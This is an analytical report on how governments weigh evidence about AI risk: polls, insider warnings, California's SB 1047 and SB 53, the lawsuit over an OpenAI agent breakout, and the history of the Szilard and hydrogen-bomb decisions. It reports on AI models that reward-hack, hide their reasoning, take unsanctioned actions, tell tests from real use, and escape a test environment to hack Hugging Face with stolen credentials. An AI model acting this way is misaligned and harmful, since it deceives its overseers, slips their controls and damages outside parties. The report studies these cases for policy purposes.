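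The companies also have reasons to play down danger. Before their share sales, they had to convince investors that their businesses were sound and governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks, as Axios noted in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. An official who discounts a company's alarming statements because of its interests should also discount this reassurance.

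### What experts and the public believe

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the expectations of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff. A Korean summary of the work, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees, who answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but very different expectations:

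| Expectation | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how that would affect jobs. The employees, who are not a sample of AI experts in general, have seen more of the technology, but they also chose to work at an AI company and benefit if it succeeds.

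A slightly older Pew Research Center study, which surveyed the public in August 2024, covered a wider range of experts and asked about hopes and fears. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. Yet similar shares of both groups wanted more control and regulation, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

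Together, these surveys suggest that the public expects less from AI than insiders do but worries about it more. That makes sense if people's concern depends more on who controls AI and who gains from it than on how capable they think it is. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

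The wording of poll questions can also frame the issue. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. That question mentioned no downside to going slower. Quinnipiac asked about safety standards that had a downside, and 86% supported independent standards even if they slowed development. But when the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters in March to weigh limited regulation against strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead, only 43% considered limited regulation the bigger risk. A third chose strict rules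 and 23% were unsure. The polls also differed in their dates and samples, among other things, so the mention of China may explain only part of the gap.

Answer options also affect survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys. In Pew's 2026 survey, which offered a middle answer that 37% chose, 9% of people were positive about AI, compared with 34% in a Quinnipiac poll that asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so that finding doesn't depend on the wording.

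Quinnipiac also asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. These figures are consistent with the researchers' median estimate of 5%, because a 5% chance of extinction is a good reason to be very concerned. But they don't measure how likely the public thinks extinction is. When Quinnipiac asked what worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

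Officials can't learn from these surveys whether a model can break into a bank. Most respondents have never used the models in dispute, and Todd found that the general public underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. But people do know how well AI performs in their own jobs. In the Anthropic survey, 26% of the adults who used AI at work said it cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less.

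Public opinion is more useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The threshold for restricting a model depends on how people weigh the risk of restricting a safe model against the risk of allowing a dangerous one, and engineers have no special authority on that. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. An official could take this as support for a lower threshold, although people might answer differently if they had to give up a product they rely on.

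### Warnings from people with inside knowledge

Outsiders can dispute a published test much more easily than a claim about a model they have never seen. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

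The sources described two technical problems. The first arises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. More capable models get better at collecting the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. The second is that researchers read models' written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but the most advanced models, according to the sources, sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a "cover story".

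In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having such models. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

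The report is evidence against the theory that the warnings are only marketing, since the employees sounded more worried than their employers and feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. But the sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these fears are in companies of that size. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a journalist than unworried ones.

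The claims about capability are easier to check than the claims about control. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone with the right software can check a proof without access to the model. No similar check exists for the claim that a model hides its reasoning, but outside testers have found related behaviour. AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them involving Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities. These findings make the employees' account more plausible, but officials would need testers with access to the unreleased models to confirm it.

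Calling a model "too unsafe to release" also frames the question, because it suggests that the remedy is to keep the model inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for coding and other internal work, which a rule that applied only at release would not cover.

In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an earlier round of warnings from insiders hardly registered in the White House and Congress. The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents came later and probably changed the discussion more than the warnings had.

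### A warning from Beijing

In September 2026, Beijing was rejecting American talk of AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering" and worried more that people would use AI to cause social disorder, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But two months later, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, Qing wrote, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

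According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The wording may still reflect only the journal's view, not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also read the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

The survival warning is one sentence in a paragraph about cross-border risks, which also covers faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military systems that leave commanders less time to decide. Qing Yuan also argues that conventional assessments cannot predict what advanced agents will be able to do. The essay contains no test results or named incidents to support the claim that models are escaping control, so it is better evidence of what Chinese officials may now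 discuss in public than of what the models can do.

Miotti starts from a similar danger and concludes that governments should ban superintelligence. Qing Yuan proposes firm safety limits but no slowdown, along with a larger role for the United Nations and for a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, and computing power and training for developing countries. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries", a clear reference to the United States, for treating AI too broadly as a security matter and for imposing export controls. The essay thus presents the danger to humanity as a reason to oppose export controls, the main American policy towards Chinese AI.

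The weakest part of the essay is its proposal that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Qing Yuan's reason is that distrust between the major powers is already holding up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. But if frontier models are escaping human control, joint risk assessment is the most urgent work.

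## Who has to prove what before a government acts

People who agree on what the problem is may still disagree about who has to prove it. The burden of proof can determine whether a company may release a model, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose a model's test results leave a 5% chance that it is dangerous. The company can release it if the government has to show that a model is probably dangerous before restricting it, but not if the company has to show that the model is almost certainly safe before releasing it.

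American law uses both approaches. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first show that it is safe and effective. But the government generally has to show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before it can force it off the market.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with AI. It is hard to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous, so a strict burden on developers could block almost every powerful model. If governments bear that burden instead, almost every model could go unrestricted, because the developer holds most of the evidence.

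### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. One danger of acting early is that governments may entrench measures that don't work.

Some of the uncertainty is scientific, because researchers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output and developers can't always predict what a new model will do. The rest comes from unequal access to information. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Competition makes both problems worse, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

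Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a test next year could be less informative than one today. How much a government will know in two years also depends on what it requires companies to disclose now.

### The case against demanding proof

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments which demand strong evidence before regulating AI will systematically neglect some risks. They don't object to evidence. Their point is that the evidence that happens to exist is a biased sample:

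- Some harms are hard to measure. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people fairly easily, but subtler prejudice in its word choices is harder to detect.
- Some harms have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and that record made it easier to neglect safety warnings.
- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.
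- Companies also produce and fund much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

Casper and colleagues add that industries have delayed regulation before by calling for more evidence. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. A year later a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Exxon's own scientists were projecting global warming by the late 1970s, yet in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer still argued that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

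Casper and colleagues print the 1965 and 1990 statements next to a 2024 letter about AI regulation and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking but proves little, because someone with a good reason to wait would use much the same words. They also chose cases in which the warnings turned out to be right. By 1965 researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted the deaths, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Cigarette makers denied their product was dangerous, whereas several AI companies publicise the dangers of theirs.

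AI developers resemble tobacco and oil companies more closely in their access to information. Those companies learned things from their own research that the public did not know, and AI developers are in a similar position with unreleased models.

### The case for waiting

A government that regulates before it understands a risk may regulate the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules based on how much computing power was used to train a model, which work less well when developers improve models by using more computing power to answer each question. Early action can also do direct harm. In 1976, after a small outbreak of swine flu at one army base, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the vaccinations after reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness.

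Regulation can also favour established companies. If a rule costs $5 million a year to comply with, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but then the rule won't cover any dangerous models those developers build.

The benefits that a rule prevents are also hard to see, as Sarma and colleagues pointed out, so officials hear much more about the harm from products they allowed than about the harm from delaying products.

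Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A bigger problem is that, at first, only a new model's developer can measure its marginal risk.

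Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AGI catastrophe are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them, and that policymakers should not act on them. This objection applies equally to low estimates. It is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to put the whole burden of proof on those who want precautions.

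### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient, for example, is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these cost less and produce the missing evidence.

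The paper lists 15 such measures, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting risk assessments and serious incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them in February 2025, and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

This is closer to their opponents' position than their paper's title suggests. One of the main articles they argue against, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticise five of the 17 for not disclosing industry ties, but the two groups could probably agree on many of the 15 measures.

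They would be more likely to disagree about which rules count as light. Casper and colleagues classify a compulsory outside risk assessment as a process rule, and point out that the leading developers have already promised to do many of the things such rules require. That is a good answer to OpenAI or Google, but not to a start-up that has made no such promises. Critics also worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that more action was necessary, and that evidence-based policy is meant to work this way.

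California's government asked for advice on the same problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) takes a middle position. It supports evidence-based policy but accepts more kinds of evidence, including modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It considers the science of testing AI too immature for a standard comparable to the randomised trials that medicine can often require. On this view, officials could act once testers had shown that a model could shut down a simulated power grid, without waiting for it to shut down a real one.

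Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach as "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems. Outside testers, whistleblowers and reports of harm would provide a check on that information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, also supports reporting by frontier developers as a way to help research.

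The California position removes one argument for inaction, that nobody has been hurt yet. It is less helpful when the evidence conflicts, and officials still have to decide how much evidence is enough. A simulation's results depend on its designer's assumptions, and the lesson from history depends on the case, since tobacco suggests acting sooner and swine flu suggests waiting.

### California's two bills

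Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California had urged him to reject it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause such harm.

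Newsom also wrote that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science, which is a reason to regulate less. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is, if anything, a reason to regulate more. He added that the bill could give the public a false sense of security and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. Despite his demand for evidence, he said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

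Fei-Fei Li, one of the three people he asked to lead the report, is a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill and had co-founded an AI company. Her background makes it harder to dismiss the report's support for transparency rules as the view of people who always wanted regulation.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
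|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety plan and follow it (large developers) |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
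| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047 would have put much of the burden on developers by requiring them to judge before release whether the risk was reasonable. Under SB 53, the state mainly has to show that a company broke its own published plan, made false statements or failed to report something, and no one has to prove whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

The evidence of danger grew between the two bills, which is why several companies strengthened their models' protections in 2025. But the demands on companies changed more than the evidence did. A disclosure rule does less damage than a ban if it turns out to be mistaken, so it is worth adopting at a lower probability of danger. However, SB 53 also prevents less, because a company can meet its main duty by publishing a weak plan and following it.

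### Who brings the evidence

If governments want evidence before they act, it matters who supplies it. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's written comments before finalizing it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied the comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, some for proposed rules and others for requests for information, to find out whether businesses flood regulators with technical material, a problem known as information capture.

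The researchers began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, copies from mass campaigns and files without readable text. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against a sample they had marked by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared different types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

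A comment of typical length contained about four citations if it came from a business, about seven if it came from a trade association, and between eight and ten if it came from a government body, civil society group or university. Individuals cited the least. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the fear of information capture. They also think the low citation counts conflict with the AI industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a possible delaying tactic. The data do not fully support this second conclusion, because the businesses that commented are not necessarily the ones that called for more evidence. Trade associations, which often represent the same firms, also cited more legal and government sources than the firms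 did. Moreover, citation counts measure only one kind of evidence. A company might give regulators valuable information by describing an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, and the study excluded reports attached to comments.

The study by Tran and colleagues also cannot show who influenced the regulators. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so their comments can't be compared with an outcome, and the study did not examine how commenters used each source. Agencies also don't always act on the comments they mention. An earlier study, cited by Tran and colleagues, looked at 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the media.

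Citing sources doesn't make a commenter neutral, either. In the self-citation analysis, 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of all references to a commenter's own work. The 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as businesses.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

An incident can change who has to explain themselves. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

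Before July, people who wanted governments to oversee AI companies' internal tests had to argue mostly from laboratory experiments. Afterwards, OpenAI had to explain what had gone wrong and why it wouldn't happen again. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI was still testing the model, although the announcement describes it as "released", so this is another case that a rule applying only at release would miss.

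Incidents are vivid but unreliable evidence of how large a risk is. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies neither dismiss a harm because the data are incomplete nor claim more certainty than they have. It treats media coverage as an early sign of what will reach the political agenda, not as a complete measure of harm. California has since alleged that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the July attack was not an isolated event. But nobody can calculate a rate or tell whether the problem is getting worse without knowing how many tests the company ran.

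An incident also shifts the burden of proof only for similar harms. The attack is strong evidence that agents can escape a badly secured test and damage outsiders, but it provides almost no evidence about biological weapons. Someone who signed the 2024 letter to Newsom could now support stricter rules for containing agents and still ask for evidence that AI could cause mass casualties.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

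On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate modern AI. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented". The complaint calls it "entirely foreseeable" and gives several reasons, none of which a court has yet tested:

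- OpenAI had warned for nearly a decade that AI could carry out cyberattacks.
- It deliberately removed or left out safeguards when it experimented with its models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's computers.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on how specific a prediction the court expects. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that hundreds of agents would attack this particular company, but an attack on some outside computer was much easier to foresee, especially if agents had already escaped. What OpenAI knew may also matter for the nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a public nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was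 hazardous.

Hindsight makes this hard to judge fairly. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Documents written before July are therefore better evidence than anyone's recollection. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes a recent New Mexico case against Meta in which the jury saw internal documents, including employees' warnings that the company had disregarded.

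OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This might help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. But it could also hurt OpenAI by suggesting that the company should have foreseen a problem the whole industry knew about. The defence is stronger if the other labs recognised the problem only after July.

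The lawsuit could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since it uses OpenAI's own warnings against the company. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if engineers describe dangers in emails, an opposing lawyer may later show those emails to a jury. They propose making documentation compulsory so that a company can't protect itself by staying silent.

SB 53 does this only in part. It generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so a break-in at another company's servers may not qualify. A separate provision covers some models that deceive their developers to get around controls. California has had to use subpoenas instead, and complains that OpenAI responded with little more than public information and redacted messages.

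More evidence may come out in court. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* counts more than 20 individual lawsuits against OpenAI, including some for wrongful death. But courts are slow, and most of the tobacco industry's internal documents became public only in the 1990s, about 30 years after the Surgeon General's report.

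## Deciding before feasibility is known, from fission to the hydrogen bomb

In the disputes over tobacco and OpenAI, a company had evidence that the government lacked. Deciding is harder when nobody has the evidence because the technology doesn't exist yet and may be impossible. Scientists and governments faced this problem with the atomic bomb in 1939 and again with the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

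In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that they had split the uranium nucleus, a reaction physicists soon named fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realized that if each split nucleus released two or more neutrons, and these split further nuclei, the reaction could grow into an explosion. He wanted physicists to count the neutrons without revealing the number to Germany, so in February 1939 he began asking colleagues to stop publishing such results.

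Most leading physicists doubted that a bomb was practical. Niels Bohr argued that only a rare form of uranium, less than 1% of the natural metal, splits easily, and that separating enough of it would take the efforts of a whole country. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. In Szilard's later account, Fermi meant about 10%, and Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if you might die of it. They disagreed only about whether 10% was high enough to act on.

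The secrecy campaign failed at first. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its neutron count in April 1939, and the Americans then published theirs. Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Szilard got Columbia University to hold back a measurement showing that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work well in a reactor. American journals soon held back other fission papers too. German physicists measured graphite themselves in 1941, got a worse result, probably because of impurities, and relied on scarce heavy water instead.

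Historians disagree about how much the secrecy contributed to this. The German army also preferred heavy water for reasons of cost, and even with a working reactor, Germany would still have been years from a bomb. The silence also drew the attention of Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet bomb.

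*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises two later assessments. Katja Grace concluded that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success, though he probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists think harder about how others might use their work. Toby Ord is more sceptical of secrecy, because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, despite its strict security. But the Soviet spying doesn't show that Szilard's campaign was useless, because he was trying to slow Germany down for a few years, which is easier than keeping a secret from every rival.

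### The advisers' report of October 1949

A hydrogen bomb releases energy by fusing light nuclei and needs an atomic bomb to set it off. Physicists had discussed such a weapon, which they called the Super, since 1942. Its main fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is cheap enough to add in almost any amount, so its power had no obvious limit. American work on it went slowly until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about three years earlier than US officials had expected. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

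The AEC asked its scientific advisers, whose chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out programme, for three kinds of reason:

- The technical doubts were fairly mild. The committee saw a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. But no experiment short of a full test could show whether a design worked, and it was unclear whether the Super would be cheaper than atomic bombs for the same area of damage.
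- The moral objection was that nobody could use the weapon only on military targets. It would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.
- The strategic argument was that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate against a Soviet Super, and that building its own would not deter the Soviets from developing one.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote in a majority annex that the weapon "should never be produced". Fermi and Rabi, in a minority annex, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

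The moral objection didn't depend on the technical doubts. Someone certain that the Super would work could have signed either annex, and would have had more reason to do so.

Galison and Bernstein (1989) point out in *In Any Light* that the advisory committee had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and never explained why it turned against the weapon just as others wanted to speed up. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He later said that Conant had changed his mind, though his view of the physics seems to have changed much less.

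### The case for building it

The physicist Edward Teller had wanted a hydrogen bomb since the war. In October 1949 he wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Soviets demonstrated one first, "our situation will be hopeless". He wanted the laboratory either to build the Super soon or to establish with reasonable confidence that it couldn't work. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, went to Washington with his colleague Luis Alvarez and warned that the Soviets might already be ahead. They had no direct evidence of a Soviet program, but they reasoned that the Soviets had an expert on the light elements and that a country behind in atomic bombs had every incentive to go straight to the next weapon.

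Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that the United States "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy". He thought that Moscow wouldn't believe an American promise not to build the hydrogen bomb, and that a later reversal might look like a hostile act. Another commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, argued that a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Both were partly right. Smyth was thinking of the programme, which is hard to stop once it has staff and factories, while Strauss was thinking of a public promise, which is awkward to break.

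Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman the fullest rebuttal of the advisers, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman* (1949). He asked why anyone would object to the Super in particular if it would do no more than existing bombs, and how its military value could be doubtful if it was far more destructive. The answer from Lee DuBridge, one of the advisers, was that the Super was good only for annihilating large cities. McMahon listed other targets, such as fleets and armies in the field, and saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many small ones that did the same damage.

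The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the hydrogen bomb. They saw an "imperative necessity" to find out whether such a bomb was feasible.

### Where the estimates matched the preferences

The two sides mostly agreed about the chance of success. AEC chairman Lilienthal sent Truman a memorandum for all five commissioners, who accepted the same odds but split three to two against building the Super (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). The two sides differed more on how long it would take, and each side's estimates matched what it wanted to do.

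| Estimate by | Chance of success | Time needed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Better than even | Within five years | Don't build |
| Lilienthal, for the five commissioners | Better than even | Probably at least three years | Three against, two for building if talks with Moscow fail |
| Strauss | Better than even | About two years | Build |
| McMahon | Highly probable | Until early 1952, a little over two years | Build |

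McMahon accused the opponents of choosing a long estimate to "dampen feelings of urgency", but his own short estimate also suited his case. Strauss estimated two years, only 16 days after the commissioners had estimated at least three in their memorandum, though he had been away when his colleagues wrote it.

Other technical claims followed the same pattern. The commissioners had warned that about ten Supers might pollute the atmosphere dangerously, while Strauss cited newer studies that put the number at many hundreds. Fermi and Rabi expected to detect a foreign test, but McMahon had heard that the fusion fuel would leave no trace that distant instruments could detect. Even within the advisers' report, the main text put the odds of developing the weapon at better than even, while the majority annex said it was "by no means certain that the weapon can be developed at all". Both statements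 could be true, but the annex's wording was more discouraging.

The argument about the Super's efficiency depended on its targets. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. McMahon calculated that destroying 1,000 square miles would take one Super or 143 atomic bombs, each destroying about 7 square miles. DuBridge thought that about 30 atomic bombs could do the same job as one Super on any realistic target, and that one Super would use the materials for eight atomic bombs. McMahon put the area of Moscow at about 120 square miles, which by his figures would take 17 atomic bombs to destroy.

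People's estimates of feasibility didn't always follow their preferences. In August 1945 a panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi reported "quite favorable technical prospects" for the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb. A month later the panel advised against building one.

### Truman's decision

Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Acheson's opinion was decisive. He had asked for Oppenheimer's view and rejected it, reportedly wondering how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The three met only twice. On 31 January 1950 they recommended that Truman proceed, and he agreed in a meeting that lasted seven minutes, according to Galison and Bernstein.

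Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, told the public that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. His letter to Lilienthal the same day was narrower, ordering the AEC to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible (*Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950).

The advisers had warned that nobody could explore this weapon without building and testing it, which would make it hard to collect evidence first and decide later. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, had made the same point in 1945 when he called "feasible" a "weasel word". Officials saw the difficulty too. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategic review that Truman ordered that day, quotes a paper's question about whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge "the more fundamental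 decisions".

It did so within six weeks. Acheson had wanted to explicitly defer the question of production, but gave way to Johnson. The day after the announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviets. On 10 March he secretly approved preparations to produce the bomb, before anyone knew whether it would work.

### The design that failed and the one that worked

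The original plan was to use an atomic bomb to ignite part of a mass of deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and let fusion spread through the rest. Deuterium burns only at hundreds of millions of degrees, and at that temperature it also loses energy quickly as radiation. Fusion can spread only if it produces heat faster than the fuel loses it. Tritium, another form of hydrogen, ignites more easily and could help start the reaction, but it had to come from reactors that could otherwise make material for atomic bombs.

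In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues found that igniting the fuel would be much harder than Teller had hoped, and the estimated need for tritium rose sharply. Ulam and Fermi then calculated that even after ignition, the reaction in the deuterium would probably die out. In November the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more ordinary atomic bombs.

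In August 1950, six months after the decision, Los Alamos' *Status of Thermonuclear Development* stated that it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible or made economic sense. Teller, the decision's strongest scientific supporter, wrote the report with the physicist John Wheeler. In 1947 Fermi had said that the project needed a theorist as able as Teller but much more pessimistic, and in 1950 he and Ulam filled that role themselves.

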